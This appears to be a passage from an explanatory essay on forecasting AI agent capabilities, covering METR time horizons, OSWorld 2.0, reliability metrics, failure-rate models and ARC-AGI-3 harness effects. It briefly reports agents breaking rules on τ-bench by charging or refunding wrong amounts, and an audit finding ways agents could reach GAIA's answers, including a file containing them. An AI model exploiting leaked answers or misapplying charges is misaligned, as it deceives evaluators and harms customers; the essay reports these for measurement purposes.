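He is right that this could happen, but the effect has a plausible limit. The largest gap METR found between contractors and the staff who maintained the code was 18-fold. Suppose specialists have no advantage on one-minute tasks and an 18-fold advantage on tasks that take contractors 16 hours. Measured in specialists' time, the ten doublings between those lengths become just under six, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 12 months. Growth would be much slower but still exponential. Kwa and colleagues describe only two repairs in full,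 too few to settle the matter, but in those the gap was smaller on the longer repair. A contractor took 16 times as long as a maintainer on the shorter one and 6 times as long on the longer one, where the contractor's fix still needed changes.

Leaked solutions seem to matter less than Witkin fears, since leaving out METR's public tasks barely changes most models' horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis recovered a trend of the same shape, which counts against his view that the noise hides any signal.

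In the comments on Witkin's essay in the newsletter Transformer, a reader pointed out that METR had found similar trends outside software engineering. Witkin replied that those benchmarks have the same faults: the human completion times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and developers train for the benchmarks.

### Nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR published a study that used nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many frontier models and at least a rough estimate of how long the tasks take people. The benchmarks included tests of contest mathematics, graduate-level science, competitive programming, and computer use (OSWorld and WebArena).

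METR used existing scores instead of running the models again. Where it had scores for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks, it fitted both the horizon and the length slope. For many benchmarks it had only an overall percentage, which can't determine both. For those, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

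OSWorld shows how this works. An agent sees screenshots of a desktop and operates ordinary programs on it. The test has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). People take a median of 112 seconds and succeed on about 72% of them. METR divides the time by the success rate to allow for failed attempts, which gives 155 seconds. In May 2025 the best published score was 42.5%, or −0.30 in log-odds. Dividing by 0.6 puts the horizon half a doubling below 155 seconds, at about 110 seconds. (This simplified version treats every task as having the median length.)

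METR found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics and software, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, but METR saw no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

The similar rate in computer use depends on the assumed slope of 0.6. If the true slope were 1.2, the same scores would imply a doubling time twice as long. METR saw this problem in competitive programming, where the real slope is much steeper than 0.6 and the shortcut made growth look faster than the full method did.

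Many of the human times are guesses, as Witkin says. For one mathematics benchmark, Kwa timed himself on 28 problems. For competitive programming, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, which is how long they had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. Such guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but an error of that size can't explain a 50-fold gap.

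The study makes it unlikely that METR's software suite is an outlier. It is weaker evidence against Marcus and Davis, who expected progress to differ where developers can't easily check answers, because a program can check the answers in nearly all of these benchmarks.

### When longer isn't harder

METR excluded a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half of the models had a length slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.8 at METR's usual slope.

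Questions about videos failed this test. On the benchmark Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. From that decline, METR calculated that the model's accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. This does not show that the model could do 17 hours of human work.

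A person can skip ahead in a video, so its length doesn't measure how long they need to answer a question about it. METR also suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, because the questions stay about the same length. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video one needs to see. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the 95% interval included zero.

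Price was no better a predictor of success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the fees that clients paid. The success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with price, though one might expect higher-priced jobs to be harder. This surprised METR because the work resembles that in other software benchmarks, and it offered no explanation. It recommends reporting the share of the fees a model earns, or its percentage score, rather than the price of the jobs it can do half the time.

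### Starting behind and growing slowly

A domain's horizon can be short because it started growing late or because it grows slowly. The table compares a software-like horizon of 100 minutes that doubles every four months with two alternatives. One is 50 times shorter but doubles at the same rate, and the other starts at 100 minutes but doubles every eight months.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to reach 8 hours | Months to reach 167 hours |
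|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 4 months | 9 | 27 |
| 2 minutes | 4 months | 32 | 49 |
| 100 minutes | 8 months | 18 | 53 |

The shorter starting horizon delays both dates by just under two years. A forecaster who knows the gap can add the delay and keep the rest of the forecast. Halving the speed delays the first target by nine months and the second by more than two years, and the delay keeps growing for later targets.

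Scores from a single date can't distinguish these cases. When a commenter on Ho's essay suggested that progress would be slower on benchmarks closer to economic output, Kwa predicted that these benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but that progress on them would occur at similar rates. METR's results for computer use fit his prediction, but its study included too few domains with short horizons to show whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

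### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

Ho expected the best OSWorld score to pass 85% by the end of 2025, but progress was a little slower. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 85.0% in June 2026, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%. Under the simplified calculation above, that is a horizon of about 17 minutes, up from 110 seconds in May 2025, or a doubling time of about four months. The growth METR had reported therefore continued for another year, if the slope of 0.6 is roughly right.

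By then the test was nearly saturated. In June, XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduced a replacement with 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the old ones. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads a guide, finds the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, and fills in an old-fashioned web form. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency in the records only by asking the user.

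Opus 4.8 got the best result in the paper, completing 20.6% of the tasks at about $72 each. Because it was scored on both tests, its two results give a rough estimate of the slope that METR had to assume. Its log-odds of success fall from 1.62 on the old test to −1.35 on the new one, where the tasks are 5.2 doublings longer (using the same 155 seconds for the old test). The slope is therefore 0.57, close to 0.6, and the new test implies a horizon of about 20 minutes.

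The agreement may be partly luck, because the tests differ in more than the length of their tasks. METR warns of this problem when a slope is calculated from two separate benchmarks. Even on the new tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24%. No model that XLANG Lab plotted completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, which is still 36 times as long as 20 minutes. Time horizons on computer-use tasks have grown quickly but have not clearly caught up with those on software tasks.

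The reasons for failure have changed, however. In the original OSWorld study, more than three quarters of a sample of 550 failures involved clicking in the wrong place. XLANG Lab found that the newer agents operate the programs well but forget instructions, miss messages that arrive during the task, guess when they should ask, and don't check their work. They spend less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes. Better clicking may have produced much of the earlier growth, and these other problems may not be solved as quickly.

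The new test isn't a perfect sample of office work either. About 90% of the tasks come from a small group of trained annotators. They learned the software from tutorials, official documentation and their own experiments, and took task ideas from online discussions and their own jobs. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely.

### Partial credit and finished work

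Each OSWorld 2.0 task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which lets XLANG Lab report two scores. If an agent earns a share $s_i$ of the credit on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, defines them as

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

The second formula counts only tasks with full credit. An agent that fills in the expenses form correctly but misses the new email may earn most of the partial credit and no binary credit.

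If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints independently, it would finish 6% of its tasks. At 97% per checkpoint, it would finish 44%. In practice, failures cluster within tasks. An agent often does one task perfectly and fails many checkpoints in another, so the gap between checkpoints passed and tasks finished is smaller than this calculation implies. Opus 4.8 has a partial score of 54.8%, which would correspond to almost no finished tasks if its failures were independent.

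The choice of score can also hide differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have nearly equal partial scores (49.5% and 48.9%), but GPT-5.5 completes 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completes 18.2%. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, it published a partial score of 62.6% and no completion rate, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page. A run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, produced almost the same partial score and a completion rate of 27.3%. Both scores are correct, but the completion rate is the relevant one for someone who wants to hand over a whole task.

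Scores rose quickly after June. In November, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, completing 44.3% of tasks with a partial score of 77.7%. Both scores are about 1.1 log-odds higher than Opus 4.8's. Partial credit therefore made AI look much more capable at any given time, but it didn't make this improvement look much faster.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The leaderboard has a second entry for Opus 5 with the same effort and tool settings, at 31.4% completed and 68.3% partial credit. Using that entry would halve the gain on both measures. In the simplified calculation, the two entries give horizons of about 74 and 39 minutes. The benchmark has also changed since June. *RSIAgent*, for example, used a release from 8 August and only the 82 tasks that run offline. A doubling time calculated from these few months would be very unreliable.

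### Messy tasks

Missing information and changing circumstances make tasks hard in software too. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors that separate real work from tests, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the task, and scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on them. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success rose at similar rates in the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

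Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its headline result. That result would have given a better idea of what those models could do in practice. But the similar growth on both halves matters more for a forecast, because it suggests that messiness delays AI by a fixed amount.

That evidence covers only a narrow range of messiness. One of the 16 factors is scoring that isn't purely automatic, but all of METR's tasks are scored purely automatically. Most also take place in environments that change only when the model acts. Even the messier half of the tasks is therefore much tidier than many jobs.

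### Passing tests and passing review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) studies the effect of automatic scoring separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model could not see the tests that the original programmers had written for their own solutions, and it passed them 38% of the time (95% interval ±19 points). Its one-hour horizon on METR's suite would predict about 44%, so these real issues were not noticeably harder by that standard.

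METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, including four that had passed the tests. They judged that none was good enough for a project to accept without changes. All 15 had at least three of five kinds of fault: incorrect core functions, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting, and other code quality problems. METR estimated that fixing the four that had passed would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job.

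Fifteen attempts by one model, on projects with unusually strict standards, are thin evidence. In METR's much larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, for 95 of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The PRs came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written each one.

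Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore counts 68% as a full score, and a model whose changes they accept 34% of the time gets 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points). About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

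METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. Its figures show what a user gets from a model given only the issue.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. If horizons double every four months, this sixfold gap amounts to a delay of 10 or 11 months.

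It is much less clear whether AI is also improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 50 by the tests but only from 2 minutes to 8 by the maintainers' decisions. Maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). But when METR kept only record-setting models, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times is more than 13 years wide, so these data can't show whether the gap is a fixed delay or a growing one.

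## Reliability and robustness

An AI agent's average score can rise while the number of tasks people can safely leave to it falls. Suppose an old model and a new one each attempt ten tasks five times. The old model always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four, so its average is 60%. The new model has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Its average is higher, but it will get all five attempts right on only about three of the ten tasks, since $0.8^5$ is 0.33. Someone who can't check the results would be better off with the old model, once they know which six tasks to give it.

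A reliable system behaves the same way on repeated runs, withstands small changes and fails predictably. Most benchmarks report a single average, which measures none of these properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, based on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

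### Measuring dependability

Consistency means getting the same result under the same conditions. An airline's agent lacks it if it approves a refund request three times out of five and refuses the identical request twice. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed, and there are $T$ tasks, the score for consistent outcomes is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2+\cdots+(2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

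A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and the refund request scores 0.04. In the opening example, the old model scores 1 and the new one would average about 0.49. Other metrics compare an agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it spends across runs.

Robustness is the part of reliability that concerns keeping performance when wording, tools or surroundings change. A travel agent lacks it if it books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM". The score divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1:

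$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests therefore scores 0.9.

Predictability is whether an agent's confidence shows when it will fail. Let $c_i$ be its stated confidence on task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The main score is

$$P = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

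A code reviewer that always gives 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time scores 0.63. It is badly calibrated because its confidence doesn't match its success rate. An agent that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence scores don't discriminate between good and bad answers, so a user can't tell from them which answers to check.

Severity concerns how much damage failures do. Two file-management agents may both succeed 80% of the time, but one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents. For each task on which an agent breaks a rule, Rabanser and colleagues give the worst violation a weight $w$ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and calculate

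$$S_{\text{harm}} = 1-\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid \text{violation}\,]$$

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average weight. The overall reliability score averages only the other three dimensions, because including safety in the average could hide a rare disaster.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customers with requests such as changing or cancelling flights. Its airline section originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors, so 26 remained.

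Each agent attempted every task five times, with the setting that adds randomness turned off where possible. One robustness test used five versions of each request, rewritten by GPT-4o with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In another, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout or server error. A third renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

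Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gives scores for both benchmarks. The set of scores with lower consistency is almost certainly GAIA's, since the study found agents less consistent on that benchmark.

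| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Rewording requests sharply lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA but had little effect on most frontier models on τ-bench. The structure of the tasks may explain much of this difference. Slightly misreading a request can lead an agent to run a completely different web search on GAIA, but it does limited damage on τ-bench because only a few sequences of actions make sense there.

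Progress also differed between dimensions. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Newer models were better calibrated, but their ability to tell successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench and stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Newer models also broke fewer rules, though the most common violation on τ-bench was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

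### How small is a small gain?

On a scale from 0 to 1, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 looks small, but it halves the distance to a perfect score. The table shows average scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* for the five least accurate and five most accurate of the 15 agents. The last two columns use unrounded averages.

| | Least accurate five | Most accurate five | Reduction in distance from 1 | Gain in log-odds |
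|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.77 | 66% | 1.9 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 44% | 0.7 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 | 20% | 0.3 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 | 57% | 1.2 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 | 53% | 0.8 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.98 | 84% | 1.9 |

Between the less and more accurate agents, accuracy differs almost four times as much as reliability in raw points, and about two and a half times as much in log-odds. (Most of these scores aren't probabilities, so log-odds serve here only to stretch the scale near 1.) Reliability therefore lags on both scales, mostly because of consistency. Safety differs as much as accuracy does. The more accurate agents broke a rule on 3% of tasks, compared with 15% for the less accurate ones, but their violations were only slightly milder.

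The consistency score makes early progress hard to see, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 17% of the time and scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while GPT-5.5 succeeds 71% of the time and scores 0.71. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time will appear to have become less reliable.

The predictability score has the opposite bias. If an agent succeeds with probability $a$ and always states $a$ as its confidence, it scores $1-a(1-a)$, which rises with accuracy once $a$ is above one half. For GPT-5.5's 79.5% on τ-bench, that formula gives 0.84, the same as its actual score. By this measure, its confidence ratings there were no more useful than stating its average success rate every time.

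The near-perfect robustness scores may be due as much to the tests as to the agents. In the published pseudocode for injecting faults, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. About a tenth of the faults remain after these retries, so roughly 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only part of what agents encounter in practice.

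Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan took more care over selection than most. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, they say they chose the metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice. But two benchmarks, each with one set of agent software, are a narrow sample. The software also needed repairs. An audit found three ways for agents to get at GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them, and a missing component had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. The study's final version corrects these problems and fixes a consistency formula that had given zero to every task without a unanimous result.

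The same post lists reasons its writers could be wrong. A straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

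### A constant rate of failure

In Toby Ord's model, each additional nine of reliability is also about equally hard to gain, but the model implies that high reliability is coming. Ord (2025) supposes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps that must all succeed, and the agent couldn't recover from mistakes. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

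With a 50% horizon of $H$, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=2^{-t/H}$$

To find the horizon $t_p$ for another success rate $p$, set $S(t_p)=p$ and take logarithms to base 2:

$$-\frac{t_p}{H}=\log_2 p, \qquad t_p=H\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

For 80% this gives

$$t_{80}=H\log_2 1.25\approx 0.32H$$

and for 99%

$$t_{99}=H\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\approx 0.0145H$$

A 16-hour horizon therefore shrinks to about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

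In this model, each of these horizons is a fixed fraction of $H$, so they all double at the same rate. The 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so it would reach any given task length about three and a half years later if the doubling time is seven months, or about two years later if it is four. Beyond 99%, each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate.

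Ord presented the constant rate as a rough fit to the data of Kwa and colleagues, and said it might not hold for other tasks. It already didn't fit the human results. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would give them a 0.4% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20% of them. (Ord puts the predicted chance at 6.25%, but that halves the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.)

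### What the 80% horizons show

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but the measured value was 15. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while Ord's model predicts three times. Their measurements do support his claim that both horizons double at the same rate, with doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon.

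In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate. The reason, explained by Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It adds a shape parameter $k$ to the constant-rate formula:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/H)^k}$$

The failure rate is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls over the course of a task if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower $k$ means a higher success rate on very long tasks but a lower one on short tasks.

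The next table shows what three curves imply for a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The second row uses METR's formula with the typical length slope of 0.6 given earlier.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Delay from 50% to 99%, with 4-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 24 months |
| METR's logistic curve | 3 h 14 min | 5 min | 31 months |
| Weibull, $k=0.6$ | 2 h 25 min | 50 seconds | 41 months |

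The three estimates of the 80% horizon agree to within about a factor of two, but at 99% the longest is 17 times the shortest. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve did. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the fit. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. However, Hamilton found little change in $k$ as models improved. If that continues, all the horizons will still grow at the same rate, but those at higher success rates will lag further behind.

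### Does the risk really fall during a task?

A falling failure rate might mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve alone can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within every task. The pooled success rate crosses 50% at about three hours. A single constant failure rate matching that point would give a success rate of 2.5% at 16 hours, but the true figure is 25%, because the agent still succeeds at half of the easier tasks. In one of Zhao's simulations, where failure rates were constant within tasks but differed between them, a Weibull fit gave a $k$ of 0.53, close to Hamilton's estimates for real models.

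Running the same task repeatedly can test whether the failure rate is constant throughout each task. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row as to succeed once on a task four times as long. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for one success, even if some tasks are riskier than others. Zhao cites a study of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents' results on a given task are thus more consistent across runs than they would be with a constant failure rate.

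That is fairly good news for users, who can learn which tasks an agent handles. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon for four successes in a row is only about five months behind the ordinary one. The implications for the agents are less clear. The risk of failure may rise during a task as errors build up, or difficulty may grow faster than the time people need. Zhao's evidence for either possibility is fragile. The five strongest models all showed the pattern on METR's original suite. On the enlarged suite, when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the pattern was no longer statistically clear for any of the strongest models.

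### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

Measuring a 99% horizon requires catching rare failures, and METR's suite has too few tasks for that, with roughly 13 per doubling of length. An agent with a 1% failure rate would usually pass all 13. In its January note, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Even then, an agent with a 99% success rate would fail only about three tasks in a range, so chance would still affect the estimate a lot.

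Broken tasks are as serious a problem as a shortage of tasks. If 2% of the tasks are impossible to pass, a perfect agent scores 98%, and every model appears to have a 99% horizon of zero. OpenAI's audits of two leading coding benchmarks found a much higher rate of faults. METR adds that tasks for measuring a 99% horizon would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take to complete them.

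METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have. But METR conceded in its January note that the 80% horizon isn't fully independent evidence, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. Zhao cites work by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

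### Later or slower?

If high reliability is only delayed, the ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons should stay about the same across generations. If reliability is improving more slowly, the ratio should grow. It was about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and about 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Over that year the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon only 2.2 times, which suggests that reliability is improving more slowly. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon starts at about 5 hours, which would make the ratio about 4 again. The evidence would be much stronger if the ratio grew similarly over several more generations, measured on enough tasks to fit the two horizons separately.

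Short tasks offer a sharper test. In Ord's model, the failure rate on a task much shorter than the 50% horizon halves each time that horizon doubles. On a task one hundredth as long as the horizon, the failure rate is about 0.7%, and after three more doublings it should be below 0.1%. If the failure rate levelled off at 2% instead, even on tasks that people had checked were sound, the 99% horizon would be zero however long the 50% horizon became. High reliability would then need a different kind of improvement from the one METR's chart shows.

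Neither test covers rewording or changes in the agent's surroundings, which METR's method holds fixed. To measure their effect, researchers would have to give successive models the same tasks in original and altered form and compare how fast the two failure rates fall. If both rates halve in the same time, robustness lags but isn't falling further behind. If the failure rate on altered tasks takes longer to halve, forecasts based on the original tasks will be more overoptimistic the further ahead they extend.

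## Hard reasoning tests and complete projects

Rewording a request or renaming a data field is a small change compared with what people meet at work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a job that comes with a scanned land-registry plan, site photographs and some measurements. The client wants a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the bathroom. The designer has to guess some of what the client wants and work with a building nobody has drawn before. It also helps to know things no client would think to mention, such as that a door can't swing open through a bathtub. No program can decide whether the result is worth paying for.

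"Real-world reasoning" here means coping with difficulties such as incomplete instructions, unfamiliar situations, the need for everyday knowledge of causes and space, and the lack of an automatic check on the answer. Some researchers build puzzles that isolate one or two of these difficulties. These are easy to score but may not resemble anyone's job. Others give AI whole projects and have people judge the results, which is more realistic but makes it hard to tell why a project failed.

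### Puzzles that people find easy

The best-known puzzles of this sort are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and counting, so schooling and memorised facts should not help much.

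When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, people with no training could solve all of its puzzles, while the best models scored about 4%. GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's largest models, scored 0.8%. A chart of these scores drawn that spring would have been almost flat. A public contest with 1,455 teams ended in November 2025 with a top score of 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle.

The large commercial models then scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores verified by the foundation that now runs the series, shows Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

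By then ARC Prize had moved on to games. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the player in a simple two-dimensional world, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out the unexplained controls, rules and goal, then plan how to win. According to The Decoder, people had solved all 135 games without instructions at launch, while the best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

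The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a model that wins only after much blind trial and error scores low. People solved every game, but that doesn't mean a typical person solves them all efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

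### One model, two scores

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). This ranking was odd because GPT-5.6 had scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% to 90.4%). OpenAI investigated and attributed the result to the harness, the software that connects a model to ARC-AGI-3's games.

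GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it acts. The official harness deleted that reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games with the same model and two settings from its own products. The first keeps the private reasoning, and the second, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

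According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it had decided to publish results both with and without these settings. Its standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed.

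GPT-6 Astra got its two scores under these two conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, both on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. The results also vary with how much reasoning the model does before each action:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
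| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning affects the score a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, a little reasoning gives a worse score than none. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into notes that are kept.

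Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that the site had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the gain was 55 percentage points. The remaining 37 points came from changing the harness. A forecaster measuring the pace of progress should use the 55-point gain. The 99.9% matters more to someone deciding whether to buy the model, because customers also get the memory features.

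Astra's 62.7% score partly measures its note-taking. As it played, it made up a compact shorthand to record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. These notes were more precise than any ARC Prize had seen from other models. A person who, like Astra, could remember only what they had written down between moves would probably also do worse than usual.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more actions than people.

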